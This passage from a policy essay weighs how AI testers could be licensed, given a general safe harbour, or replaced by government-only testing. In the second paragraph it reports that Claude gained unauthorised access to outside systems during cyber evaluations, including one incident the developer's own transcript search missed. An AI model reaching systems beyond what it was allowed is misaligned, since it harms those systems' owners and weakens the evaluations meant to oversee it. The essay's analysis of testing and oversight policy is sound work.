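A government that decides who may test AI for failures can choose testers who are unlikely to find embarrassing ones. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down their findings to please the technology industry, although others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Published criteria, a public list of testers and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to see. A hostile official could still delay an application indefinitely, so the law should also set a deadline for decisions.

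Critics can also object that authorised developers would be testing themselves, and Anthropic has supplied some evidence for this concern. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its cyber evaluations, it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. The company found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, to review. Self-testing has some value, since Anthropic found three of the incidents itself and published them. But preparing for an outside review led it to an incident that its own search had missed, which supports giving outsiders the records as well as the model.

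Most independent researchers would still be unable to run the prohibited tests, since few could meet the requirements for storing abuse images or weapons protocols. A referral system would let them contribute something. A researcher who suspected that a model would produce something illegal could report this, without testing it, to an approved tester, who would have to check it and reply. This is slower than letting the researcher run the test, and it depends on the approved tester taking reports from strangers seriously.

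Approval may also mislead customers, who may conclude that a model is safe because a government-approved tester examined it, even when the tester had four days and looked only at hacking. The accord's deadlines carry a similar risk, since a company can announce in January that it has an auditor long before the auditor has found anything. It would help if companies had to publish, with the result, a short statement of what the tester did not examine.

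The most worrying possibility is that an optional permit becomes mandatory. Americans can currently ask a model about pathogens and grade its answers without permission. Once a licensing office exists, officials may want everyone who does such work to apply to it. NSA's reported proposal to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography in the AI industry suggests this could happen. A scheme meant to expand testing could then reduce it. The statute should state that it only adds permissions, and that tests that were lawful before it passed need no approval afterwards.

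### A safe harbour for everyone, or testing by government alone

A general legal safe harbour would protect any good-faith tester who met its conditions, without a list of approved organisations. For most AI testing this is the better choice. A student who shows that a chatbot gives bad medical advice has harmed nobody, and a court can decide later whether the student acted in good faith. Companies' voluntary safe harbours already provide some of this protection.

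A general safe harbour is a poor choice for abuse images and weapons protocols, because a later finding of bad faith would not undo the damage. Good faith also does not guarantee competence. UK AISI had good motives in July, but that did not protect the software maintainer.

Leaving the prohibited tests to governments would keep the material in fewer hands and require little new law. It is the only workable choice for nuclear secrets, where officials have to judge the answers anyway. For other subjects, the main problem is capacity. A developer may have to repeat a test after every fix, and during critical periods Anthropic was in touch with the government testers daily. An agency with $10 million a year could not keep that up for every company, and a change of administration might end the work.

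As a middle course, the government-funded research centres could run the prohibited tests in secure facilities for any developer that asked, giving small companies the same service as large ones. They would still depend on government contracts, which an administration that disliked their findings could decline to renew. Congress could reduce that risk by setting their testing budgets several years ahead and requiring them to publish at least the names of the models they test.
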